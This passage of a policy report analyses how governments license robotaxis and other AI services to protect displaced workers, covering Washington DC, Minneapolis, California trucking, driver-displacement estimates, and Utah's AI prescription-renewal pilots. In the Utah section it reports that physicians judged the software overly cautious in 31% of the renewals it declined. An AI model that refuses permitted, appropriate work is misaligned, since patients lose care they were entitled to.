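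Political opinion outside the committee had also turned against rapid legalisation. On 15 October the councillor Janeese Lewis George, then the presumptive next mayor, wrote in a statement published by the local blog PoPville that "DC is facing a jobs crisis" and that rushing to legalise autonomous vehicles was irresponsible. Lewis George urged the council not to rush Waymo legislation that year (Prince Of Petworth (2026), in *JLG*), and also cited the job losses that people expect from AI in general, which no robotaxi permit could prevent.

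The charge of haste is hard to reconcile with the bill's timetable. The law would not have taken effect until the council had funded it in a budget, the mayor had signed it and Congress had had 30 days to review it. The department would then have had 225 days to open applications, and companies would have needed at least 90 days and 75,000 miles of driverless testing in the District before applying. Rogers concluded that paid service was unlikely before 2028 even if the council passed the bill in 2026.

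Opponents still had good reason to fight at this stage, because the May text did not require the department to hold a hearing or take public comments on any company's application. Drivers would have had no formal say afterwards, so those who wanted better terms had to get them into the law itself.

### Minneapolis and the cost of a monitor

Minneapolis tried to impose a single strong condition, a safety monitor, instead of a package of conditions. The monitor would have needed a driver licence, and the company a city licence. The council passed the ordinance on 1 October. The next day, Mayor Jacob Frey said in an interview about his veto that the rule "doesn't make sense", according to Longworth (2026), in *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*. On 15 October the council voted 7 to 5 in favour of an override, short of the nine votes needed, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City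 Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. Supporters have promised another attempt, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

The effect of a monitor on the business is easy to work out with invented but plausible numbers. Suppose an hour of ride-hailing costs $28, of which $20 pays the driver and $8 covers the car. An hour of driverless service might cost $20, because the car is more expensive and the company has to pay for software, cleaning and remote help. The robotaxi is $8 cheaper. Now add a monitor at $16 an hour:

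cost per hour with a monitor = $20 + $16 = $36

The robotaxi now costs $8 more than the service it was supposed to undercut. That result depends on the figures used, but no company would knowingly pay for both the automation and the worker it replaces unless the cars were attracting passengers for some other reason or the company expected the rule to disappear. A test fleet can run at a loss with staff in the cars, as Waymo's does in Minneapolis, but a commercial fleet can't do so for long.

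Waymo therefore called the ordinance "a de facto ban", and Frey's spokesperson called it "a back door ban". The description is fair. If companies had accepted the condition, one person per car would have kept a job, at the minimum wage and without driving. If they had stayed away, which was far more likely, existing drivers would have kept their passengers. Either outcome would have protected some workers, but neither would have produced money for training or compensation.

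Supporters presented the monitor requirement as an interim measure. Council member Robin Wonsley called it a basic protection while the city worked out a full set of rules, and the ordinance would not have taken effect until October 2027 (MPR News). The city could have used that year to negotiate, with the requirement taking effect if talks failed. This would have given the city leverage only if it could enforce the requirement, and it is unclear whether Minnesota cities have the authority to act on their own. The state has no specific law on driverless cars, and a bill to create one failed in the legislature in the spring. Frey's spokesperson also called the ordinance "a bait for the state", which could respond by removing Minneapolis's power to regulate driverless cars altogether (MPR News).

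The Boston ordinance that the Teamsters backed in 2025 would have started with a study. A study might give a city better evidence for its demands, but it would not oblige a company to do anything, so the city would still have to bargain.

### Job loss is rarely a legal ground for refusal

Even if the District's bill had passed, its officials could not have turned a company away to protect drivers. The May text told the department to deny an application only on three grounds:

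- the applicant was not in good standing in the testing programme
- the applicant had failed to supply required information after a second chance
- its cars would pose an unreasonable risk to public safety

The text defined an unreasonable risk as a greater danger of injury or death than a human driver of average competence poses. A company whose cars were slightly safer than that driver would therefore have been entitled to a permit, even if the department's report had predicted that thousands of people would lose work. The report was meant only to guide spending from the fund.

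California's system has the same limit. Staff at the state's utilities commission (CPUC) referred San Diego's argument about harm to taxis to the commission's rulemaking, and the commission's 2026 proposed decision does not address displaced drivers either.

People who fear for their jobs argue about safety because officials have to respond to safety concerns. The Minneapolis sponsors cited both jobs and safety, and Teamsters leaders in California asked the CPUC to suspend Waymo's permit after one of its cars struck a child. A union can sincerely believe that the cars are dangerous and also want to keep its members employed. But a safety argument can win only safety remedies, which end once the company corrects the fault. Regulators cannot respond to a software fault by making the company pay for retraining.

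The argument also weakens as evidence grows that robotaxis are safe. If they crash much less often than human drivers, a city that has relied on safety to protect its drivers will lose that justification, although the drivers' losses will be as large as before. And if Congress adopts the replacement text of the SELF DRIVE Act, refusing a permit on safety grounds would carry more legal risk than setting a cap that openly protects jobs.

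A legislature can write the terms into the law itself, as Allen did with the mileage charge, the fund and the right to organise. A company then owes the money because it operates in the District, and no official has to prove that a driver's lost income is a safety hazard. Congress, state legislatures and the District's council can all do this, but an ordinary city can do it only if the state has left it the power.

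### Driverless trucks in California

California's dispute over heavy trucks is an example of a government giving up a ban without asking for anything in return. For years the state allowed robotaxis but barred driverless vehicles of more than about 10,000 pounds. Unions wanted the legislature to require human operators on such trucks. They backed several bills to restrict or ban driverless trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed at least one, according to FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*.

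Requiring a human operator in driverless trucks would take away the saving on wages and could also limit how long the trucks run. Federal rules limit how many hours a truck driver may work before resting, and FreightWaves reports that the industry expects driverless trucks to move freight faster partly because they don't have to stop. If the same limits applied to the operator, companies would lose the night-time miles.

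In April 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that allow driverless heavy trucks after several stages of testing. Officials seem to have spent much of the long wait before that writing the rules, so the delay may not have been a victory for drivers. Earl Adams Jr., a former federal trucking official who now works for the self-driving truck company PlusAI, told FreightWaves that California wanted proper regulations in place first and "it just took time". Adams has an interest in describing the state as willing to allow the trucks. Whatever the reason for the delay, the department had no authority to require retraining or severance as a condition of approval, and the governor had rejected the unions' legislation, so the ban ended without any terms for truck drivers.

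The Teamsters sued the DMV in Alameda Superior Court in August, arguing that the department had to count the jobs affected by its rules, not that it had to protect them. According to the union, state law requires an economic study of major regulations, and the DMV avoided it by using a shorter process for rules with costs or benefits below $50 million in their first year. The union says the department estimated that driverless trucks would eliminate no jobs. It also accuses the DMV of ignoring the danger to other motorists, and asks the court to make the department repeal the rules.

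An estimate of zero job losses is implausible for the long run but could be close to right for the first year. Companies have to complete their testing before they can haul freight commercially, and PlusAI did not plan commercial deployment until 2027. A test that looks only at the first year will tend to miss the job losses from any technology that a government admits in stages, because the stages delay those losses. This does not settle whether California's courts would accept the DMV's reading.

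If the union wins, the old ban would return for a time and the DMV would have to publish a forecast of lost jobs. The DMV could then adopt the same rules again. The forecast might still help drivers, because legislators would find an official number harder to ignore than a union's warning. The industry would dispute any such number, because it argues that driverless trucks will save lives and relieve a shortage of drivers (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*). If companies cannot fill the jobs, some of the trucks would not displace any drivers.

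The union's other hope was the November 2026 election for governor. Xavier Becerra, one of the candidates, promised to reverse the truck rules if elected. Newsom's successor takes office in January 2027 and could direct the DMV to rewrite the rules, or sign the kind of bill Newsom vetoed. The Teamsters cite a poll in which four in five California voters supported a human operator in every self-driving truck and delivery vehicle. That support could give a new governor a reason to bargain with the industry, which can't be done through the lawsuit or the DMV.

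### When a bargain is possible

A company will accept terms for workers only if they cost less than it would lose by holding out:

most a company will accept = value of entering now − value of holding out

Suppose entering a city now is worth $30 million to a robotaxi company. If it refuses the city's terms, there is a 50% chance that Congress or a friendlier council will let it in later without conditions, when entry will be worth $20 million. Holding out is then worth $10 million on average, so the company would accept terms costing up to $20 million. If it is sure of getting in later, it will accept terms costing only up to $10 million. If officials have no power to refuse it, it can enter now without conditions and has no reason to accept terms that cost it anything.

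California is an example of the last case. The DMV and the CPUC must approve a company that meets their requirements, so drivers' groups have nothing to withhold from Waymo. Minneapolis was in the middle, because its power to refuse was uncertain and the company could reasonably expect the state to step in. The District had the strongest position of the three, since its law already keeps driverless service out and nobody has to defend a new refusal.

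But a company also has to believe that accepting the terms will get it a permit. Between May and November, Allen tightened the cap, added bargaining rights and gave the regulator power over remote work. The committee still voted no, so a company that had agreed to all of it would still have had no permit. The next sponsor will have trouble persuading Waymo to concede more unless a majority of the council says in advance what it would vote for.

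Some opponents may reject any terms. A driver who doesn't yet compete with robotaxis is choosing between no robotaxis and robotaxis plus a share of the fund, and a share worth about $70 over three years is poor compensation. Refusing the service on those terms made sense, at least for drivers who expected the ban to last. Other opponents, such as the machinists, asked for amendments. A legislature can't easily tell the two groups apart, because a group that would accept better terms has good reason to sound as if it wouldn't.

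The only practical way to find out whether drivers would accept compensation is to offer them enough to be worth taking. If 1,000 drivers in the District each lost $10,000 a year to 800 robotaxis, compensating them in full would cost $10 million a year. Those cars might drive 40 million miles a year, so the cost would be 25 cents a mile. That is more than three times the November charge, and all of it would go to drivers. It would add about $2 to a trip that takes eight miles of driving, including empty miles. Passengers and companies might well pay that. The District's council never put such an offer to either side, so the November vote is weak evidence that drivers would have refused it.

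## How many jobs a delay protects and what it costs

The figure of 1,000 displaced drivers in the District of Columbia example was an assumption, because nobody has counted how much work robotaxis take from human drivers. A city that wants to delay the cars, or to compensate the people they displace, needs at least a rough estimate. It also needs to know how a delay would harm residents, above all through injuries that robotaxis would have prevented.

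### Drivers' pay in robotaxi cities

Most of the measurements come from one company, Gridwise, which makes an app that drivers use to track their work on Uber, Lyft and other platforms. Gridwise sells this data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its reports compare averages in robotaxi cities with averages elsewhere. The pay figures below come from The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, and the platform fees come from Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*.

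| Place | Hourly pay, July 2024 to July 2025 | Share of the fare kept by the platform, spring 2024 to spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −46.3% |
| Austin | −5.3% | −18.4% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −3.3% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | −12.9% |
| Atlanta | Not reported | −28.7% |
| United States | +1.0% | +6.9% (outside the five cities) |

In the year to July 2025, drivers in robotaxi cities did worse than drivers elsewhere. Gridwise Analytics (2026) extended the comparison to the end of 2025 and found that trips per hour fell nearly twice as fast in the five robotaxi cities as nationwide, and that hourly pay fell in three of them. This would be expected if robotaxis took some of the trips and most drivers stayed, because they would be sharing less work.

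By spring 2026, the median passenger in San Francisco still paid $16.95, as two years earlier, but the median fee the platform kept had fallen from $3.10 a trip to $1.64, and drivers earned 16% more per quarter. Uber and Lyft may have cut their share to keep drivers while competing with Waymo. In Los Angeles, by contrast, drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026), which also relies on Gridwise data. Gridwise warns that its comparison "can't separate the effect of AV service from other market factors".

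These averages also leave out drivers who have given up and deleted the app. *Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024) found that low-earning taxi drivers left the trade faster after ride-hailing arrived, while high earners mostly stayed. If the same thing is happening in San Francisco, average pay could rise while the total work for human drivers falls.

Other evidence comes from the parties to the dispute. The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union reports lower pay and longer waits between rides since Waymo's launch there in June 2025. It has members' accounts and screenshots but no aggregated data, and it accepts that petrol and insurance costs may have contributed, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, says the company is recruiting fewer drivers in Atlanta and Austin and that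 those who remain are "making more money". This is at least possible, as UCLA Anderson Review describes an economic model in which adding automated cars to a ride-hailing fleet need not hurt drivers and might help them, depending on how the platform assigns trips. Uber has not published the pay records that would test Khosrowshahi's statement.

There seem to be no published measurements of drivers' trips or pay in Wuhan, where Baidu runs one of the largest Chinese robotaxi services. The nearest evidence is from Deng and colleagues, who interviewed 18 robotaxi riders in China and found that they had first tried the service largely because it was cheap. That suggests stronger competition with human drivers than in San Francisco, where Waymo charges more than Uber, but interviews with 18 riders cannot show how much work drivers lost.

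Regulators could get a better answer from trip data. Waymo has expanded area by area on known dates, so a researcher could compare drivers' trips just inside and just outside each new boundary, before and after each expansion. California already collects data on Waymo's trips by census tract but redacts it from what it publishes. A permit condition requiring the release of that data to researchers, along with matching data from Uber and Lyft, would cost very little.

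### How many drivers a fleet replaces

Without such a study, the size of the service gives a rough guide. Dividing Waymo's weekly trips by the number of vehicles in its 2026 recall, both from Popa, gives:

500,000 trips ÷ 3,871 vehicles ≈ 129 trips per vehicle per week

The two figures date from different months, and the fleet has probably grown since the recall, so 129 is approximate. The calculation includes every vehicle, so it already accounts for cars that are charging or under repair.

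The average also hides large differences between cities. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, lists Bloomberg's fleet counts for September 2026, which include more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and at least 3,800 in the whole country. State data show about 357,000 Waymo rides a week in California that month, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That makes up to 170 trips per vehicle per week in California and about 84 elsewhere, where many of the services are new. (Herger's own estimate of 4 million trips a month nationwide is too high. It assigns 1.4 million monthly rides to the Bay Area alone, which is about the total for all of California.)

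A full-time driver's weekly trips have to be an assumption too. Forty hours at two trips an hour comes to 80. For a fleet at the 800-vehicle limit that the District of Columbia considered, the number of full-time drivers whose trips the cars could carry is:

driver-equivalents = vehicles × trips per vehicle ÷ trips per driver = 800 × 129 ÷ 80 = 1,290

| Trips per robotaxi per week | Driver does 60 trips a week | 80 trips | 100 trips |
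|---|---|---|---|
| 84 (newer services) | 1,120 | 840 | 670 |
| 129 (national average) | 1,720 | 1,290 | 1,030 |
| 170 (California) | 2,270 | 1,700 | 1,360 |

These are upper estimates because they assume that a human driver would have carried every passenger, when some would have taken a bus, driven themselves or stayed at home. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) tested this with e-mailed receipts from Los Angeles, Phoenix and the Bay Area. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell by 13.8% among riders who had started using Waymo and by 13.2% among riders who never had. The Waymo users' total rideshare trips rose from 22.8 to 25.3.

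Those figures imply that Waymo took almost nothing from Uber, but the Waymo group had only 268 people, who had chosen to try the service and already used Uber far more than other riders. People whose travel was growing anyway may have been the most likely to sign up. *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site, gives YipitData's estimates of the robotaxi share of ride-hailing spending as 15% in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix. It is hard to believe that a service of that size takes no work from drivers. If half the trips were new, the 800 cars would displace about 645 full-time drivers instead of 1,290.

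The lost work would be spread across drivers, so 1,290 people would not be dismissed. In a city with 20,000 drivers, the 800 cars would take an average of about five trips a week from each. Full-time drivers would feel this most, and some part-time drivers would barely notice.

### When attrition can absorb the change

Drivers leave the trade every year through retirement or a change of job. If robotaxis arrive no faster than drivers leave, a city can in principle automate without pushing anyone out. The condition is:

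vehicles added per year × drivers replaced per vehicle ≤ drivers × yearly exit rate

Suppose a city has 20,000 full-time drivers, 10% of them leave each year, and each robotaxi replaces two drivers, a little more than the 1.6 implied by the national average. Two thousand drivers leave each year, so the city can admit up to 1,000 vehicles a year. All of these inputs are assumptions, and the limit depends on each. If only 5% of drivers leave each year, the limit is 500 vehicles. If 10% leave but each vehicle replaces only one driver, it is 2,000.

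The limit also shrinks over time. After the first year 18,000 drivers remain, and 10% of them is 1,800, which allows 900 more vehicles. After five years the city would have admitted about 4,100 vehicles and would have about 11,800 drivers left. A cap that stayed at 1,000 a year would start displacing drivers in the second year.

New drivers undo the effect. With entry included, the condition becomes:

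vehicles added per year × drivers replaced per vehicle ≤ drivers × (exit rate − entry rate)

If new drivers equal to 5% of the workforce join each year while 10% leave, the limit falls from 1,000 vehicles to 500. If as many join as leave, the limit falls to zero, and every robotaxi that replaces a driver puts pressure on drivers' earnings, however slowly the city admits the vehicles.

More drivers join when pay rises. In January 2024 Seattle set a minimum for each app-based delivery of $0.44 a minute plus $0.74 a mile, or $5 if that was higher. According to NBER's *Impact of Minimum Pay Rules on Gig Delivery Drivers*, base pay per task doubled, but tips fell, drivers found fewer tasks and their monthly earnings did not rise. An, Garin and Kovak attribute this to free entry, with people joining until longer waits between tasks cancel the gain. A cap on robotaxis could fail to raise drivers'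 earnings for the same reason. Consistent with this, Abraham and colleagues found that taxi drivers lost less to ride-hailing, or nothing, in cities that limited the size of the taxi fleet.

A city that relies on attrition therefore has to limit new drivers, as New York did in 2018, as well as new robotaxis. This shuts out people who want the work. Uber's decision to recruit less in Atlanta and Austin has a similar effect, but the company can reverse it at any time.

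Officials should take the exit rate from the years before the launch or from a similar city without robotaxis. If they measure it after robotaxis have arrived, they will count drivers who left because their earnings collapsed, and the condition will seem to hold at almost any pace.

Los Angeles gives an idea of how often such a cap would bind. Waymo had over 600 vehicles there in October 2025, according to KQED's *Waymo Continues To Increase Its Footprint In Los Angeles* (2025), and over 900 by September 2026, an increase of roughly 330 a year. At California's 170 trips per vehicle, each one replaces about 2.1 drivers, so the fleet took over the work of some 700 more full-time drivers a year. If 10% of drivers left each year and nobody joined, a city with 7,000 full-time drivers could have absorbed that without a cap. Drivers there have still been earning less, which suggests that new drivers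 joining, or existing drivers' reluctance to leave, matters more now than how fast robotaxis arrive. That could change if Waymo's fleet there grows faster.

### Injuries that robotaxis would have prevented

On surface streets, Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In a peer-reviewed comparison over 56.7 million miles, injury crashes were 92% lower for pedestrians, 82% lower for cyclists and 96% lower at intersections, according to Waymo's summary of the paper. The company has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. Waymo gives these rates per million miles:

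| Crashes | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The rates for human drivers come from police records for the same cities, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. Many people don't report minor injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human drivers' injury rate to allow for the missing 32%.

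Outside researchers reach the same conclusion with somewhat different numbers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The advantage was nearly as large against recent cars with modern driver assistance.

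The figures have limits that matter for a permit decision. They leave out freeways, where California has barred Waymo from driving. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). Waymo has also driven too few miles so far for a reliable comparison of deaths.

Empty robotaxis complicate comparisons with human drivers. About half of the driverless crashes that Jang examined had nobody in the robotaxi. A human-driven car always contains at least one person who can be hurt, so its crashes are more likely to cause an injury even if the two vehicles drive equally well. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving a driverless car caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only robotaxis with a passenger raises the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. They affect how badly people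 are hurt in a crash but do not explain why Waymo has fewer crashes.

Empty driving also changes what a city gains per trip. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider on board. Suppose a city refuses 800 robotaxis for a year. At the 40 million miles a year assumed for the District, they would have driven about 21 million with passengers. What the refusal costs depends on how those passengers travel instead:

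injury crashes avoided = human miles replaced × 3.77 − robotaxi miles × 0.67 (miles in millions)

| How passengers would otherwise travel | Human-driven miles replaced | Injury crashes the 800 cars would avoid in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing, with passengers on board for 58% of miles | 36 million | About 109 |
| Their own cars | 21 million | About 52 |
| Public transport, or no trip | None | None; about 27 more crashes |

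About seven of the crashes in the first row would involve a serious injury. The cars also displace the most drivers in that row, because every passenger comes from a human-driven trip. By these two estimates, the city would protect 1,290 full-time jobs for a year and have 109 more injury crashes, or about 12 years of one driver's work for each crash. Robotaxis do best when they carry passengers who leave their own cars at home, since those passengers are safer and no driver loses a fare. The third row supports David Zipper's worry about added traffic.

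The estimates assume that ride-hailing drivers crash as often as the average driver in the same city. If they drive more carefully, a delay costs less than the table shows.

### Fares, waiting and the new jobs

Passengers in the Bay Area would not save money on the average trip if Waymo replaced Uber today. A Waymo ride costs $19.69 on average, an Uber $17.47 and a Lyft $15.47, according to prices from the comparison service Obi in The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. Competition doesn't seem to have lowered Uber's and Lyft's fares either, since the median has not changed in two years. People who pay extra for a Waymo presumably value something else, such as having the car to themselves, and a delay takes away that choice. Chinese passengers' reasons for trying robotaxis suggest that they are cheaper than human drivers in some cities, and a delay there would cost passengers more. The price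 gap between Waymo and Uber is narrowing, so robotaxis may become the cheaper option in California too.

Evidence on waiting times is thinner and does not clearly favour robotaxis. University of Maryland researchers warn that expansion could increase both congestion and waits (Maryland Smith, *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis*, 2026).

A delay also postpones the jobs that robotaxis create. *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (GW Engineering, 2025) explains that removing the driver splits the work among remote operators, customer support, maintenance crews and people who deal with incidents. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) describes former Lyft drivers who now clean and service the cars. Some gig workers have earned as much as $24 for closing a door that a Waymo passenger left open,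 and towing a stranded car can pay $80 (Fortune, 2026).

There are far fewer of these jobs than driving jobs. Electric robotaxis may need to visit a depot several times a day, where they charge and staff clean and check them, according to Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao (2026), in *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge*. If a car makes three visits a day and each takes 15 minutes of someone's time, 800 cars provide about 105 full-time jobs. Remote work adds fewer. Waymo's staff helped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026. If each time took five minutes, that is about 13,500 hours, or 26 full-time workers. Even if they spent three-quarters of each shift waiting for a call, about 100 people could look after the state's 2,100 cars, and about 40 could look after 800. Depot and remote work together replace only about a ninth of the 1,290 driving jobs, though repairs and customer support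 would add to the total. The hours per car will probably fall as companies learn to run larger fleets. At the end of 2025 there were only about 8,000 commercial robotaxis in the world, according to the International Energy Agency figures in Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*.

### How each side answers

People who oppose a delay can point out that, unlike the drivers who know it keeps them in work, pedestrians hurt during the delay never learn that a robotaxi would not have hit them. Waymo estimated that its cars, at 4 million miles a week, were preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days. Money can also make up for a driver's lost trips, but it is a poor substitute for avoiding a serious injury.

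Supporters of a delay reply that the safety gain will still be there in a year or two, whereas a career driver may not recover from being pushed out. This is only partly right, because the people injured during the delay don't get their health back either. A better argument for delay is that robotaxis take money out of the local economy. A driver in Phoenix pays rent and buys lunch there, while a robotaxi's fares go to Alphabet's headquarters in California, according to Quartz. Counting only drivers' lost earnings therefore leaves out the losses to the shops and garages where they spent them.

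The two sides are closer on compensation than on delay. Atlanta's drivers' union has asked for a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride, to pay for training and grants. Waymo has offered to create a $20 million fund for displaced drivers. With about 200 cars in Atlanta each making 129 trips a week, the fee would raise between $670,000 and $1.3 million a year, so it would take 15 to 30 years to match Waymo's offer. Those cars carry about as many trips as 320 full-time drivers would, so the fee comes to between $2,100 and $4,200 a year per job. That would help pay for a training course, but it would not replace a full-time income. The union would have trouble getting more, because Georgia law broadly permits driverless cars and the city has no permit to withhold.

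## Whether permits can reach AI services that need no vehicle

Atlanta's drivers could still get a permit system if Georgia's legislature changed its mind, because robotaxis have to use Georgia's roads. A translator in Atlanta who loses work to software has no similar prospect. The software may run on servers in another state, and neither its seller nor the former client who now subscribes to it needs a government's permission. Programmers and customer service workers are in the same position. Doctors, therapists and lawyers are better protected, because the law already reserves some of their work for people with a licence.

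### What makes a robotaxi easy to license

Officials can control robotaxis because the cars are physically present, run on public streets, belong to a company that regulators can identify, and fail where people can see it. Few other AI services have all these features, but some have others that serve the same purpose.

| Service | Where officials can step in | Who is answerable | How failures come to light |
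|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | The street | The company that runs the fleet | Crashes and stalled cars |
| Prescription renewal | The pharmacy | The company and a named physician | Pharmacists, reviewing physicians, patients who fall ill |
| Therapy chatbot | The company's advertising | The company, if it claims to offer therapy | Rarely, because conversations are private |
| Legal help tool | The court where the user files a document | The developer or the user, depending on the state | A court rejects the document |
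| Translation, programming, customer service | Nowhere obvious | The firm that uses the software | The firm or its customers notice |

Regulators can enforce prescribing permits at the pharmacy, much as they can enforce robotaxi permits on the street. A prescription is useless until a licensed pharmacist fills it, so a company that renewed prescriptions without authority would need thousands of pharmacists to risk their own licences. A therapy chatbot needs nobody else's cooperation, which makes it much harder to police.

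### Tasks that the law reserves for licensed people

A licence to practise medicine, therapy or law is issued to a person, as a driver licence is, and software cannot hold one. A company that wants software to do work that requires such a licence must therefore put a licensed person in charge or persuade the state to make an exception. An exception for one named company, with conditions and an end date, is effectively an operating permit.

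**Prescription renewals in Utah.** In October 2025, Utah made such an exception for Doctronic, a company whose software answers medical questions. The state's licensing division promises not to enforce certain rules on unlicensed practice while the software renews existing prescriptions, under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed despite its title. The software may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. It can renew 192 drugs, for conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to Mello's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

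To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects and other medicines. The software then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. A renewal costs $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, while a video visit with one of Doctronic's physicians costs $39.

The agreement sets the pace by requiring less human review as evidence accumulates:

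1. Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals directly and physicians check all of them afterwards.
3. After that, physicians check a monthly sample of 5% to 10%.

The state has since tightened the first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 reviewed prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must approve the move. The drug list has about nine classes, so if each class is its own group, physicians would have to review roughly 2,250 renewals instead of 250. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first stage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

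Fierce Healthcare also reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. In 31% of the cases the software declined to approve, physicians thought its decision was overly cautious. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, so the state has started an independent review. In an earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, officials said they had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. They also said outside testers had found weaknesses a hostile user might exploit.

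Doctronic's agreement lists the agreement rates that the state will measure but sets no pass mark. A later pilot by Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, is stricter. Physicians must agree with its software in more than 98% of the first 250 cases, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. That allows at most four disagreements, whereas a 91% agreement rate would produce about 22. The patients and drugs differ, but a pass mark gives the state more control over the pace of deployment than a count of cases does.

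In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), through which doctors regulate their own profession, recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It complained that the state had not consulted it and warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that physician review shrinks as the pilots advance. The pilot continued, and the office set up a joint working group with the board. Physicians know the risks best, but they also have a professional interest in who may prescribe. Utah gave the decision to officials outside the profession, which makes regulatory capture less likely but meant that the board raised its safety concerns after patients had begun using the service.

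Patients have gained most from the pilot so far, through a lower price and less waiting in a state where all but five counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. Doctronic gains experience that its competitors lack. Physicians lose little paid work for now, because they often renew prescriptions without seeing the patient. In the third stage, though, only 50 to 100 of every 1,000 renewals would need a physician's review. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, but the agreement doesn't limit how many renewals one physician may sign. The District of Columbia's bill would have let a regulator set a similar limit for remote operators. Utah requires insurance, monthly reports and disclosure to patients, and bans the sale of their data, but it requires nothing on behalf of clinical staff whose work the software might take over.

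By October 2026 Utah was allowing AI to do more than renew prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne creams. Physicians must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients in advance. They must then check prescriptions for the next 500 patients daily, after they are issued, and after that review a weekly sample until the pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

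These permits also depend on federal tolerance. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether the Nolla app is a medical device that needs Food and Drug Administration clearance. The agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Doctronic's case, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

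**Therapy in Illinois.** Since August 2025, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* has allowed only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, and to draft treatment plans that they review and approve. They may not let it talk to clients therapeutically, detect clients' emotions or make treatment decisions. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. If the state counted every client conversation as a violation, a chatbot company could owe up to $10 million for 1,000 conversations, a much stronger deterrent than the $20,000 fine California imposed on Uber in 2012.

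The act reserves certain tasks for people and has no pilot or application process through which a company could earn an exception. Protecting jobs was part of the appeal. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes a description of the law's aims that includes "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". The act's own statement of purpose covers only the safety of people seeking therapy and their freedom of choice. Therapists benefit because they keep the conversations with clients and can still use software to cut their paperwork. People who cannot find or afford a therapist bear much of the burden if a chatbot would have helped them.

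The ban also has a gap like the one that let ride-hailing avoid the taxi cap. It exempts public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, and it defines therapeutic communication as taking place in a clinical or professional setting. It therefore probably does not cover someone confiding in a general-purpose chatbot at home. If many people do this, therapists could lose clients to these chatbots.

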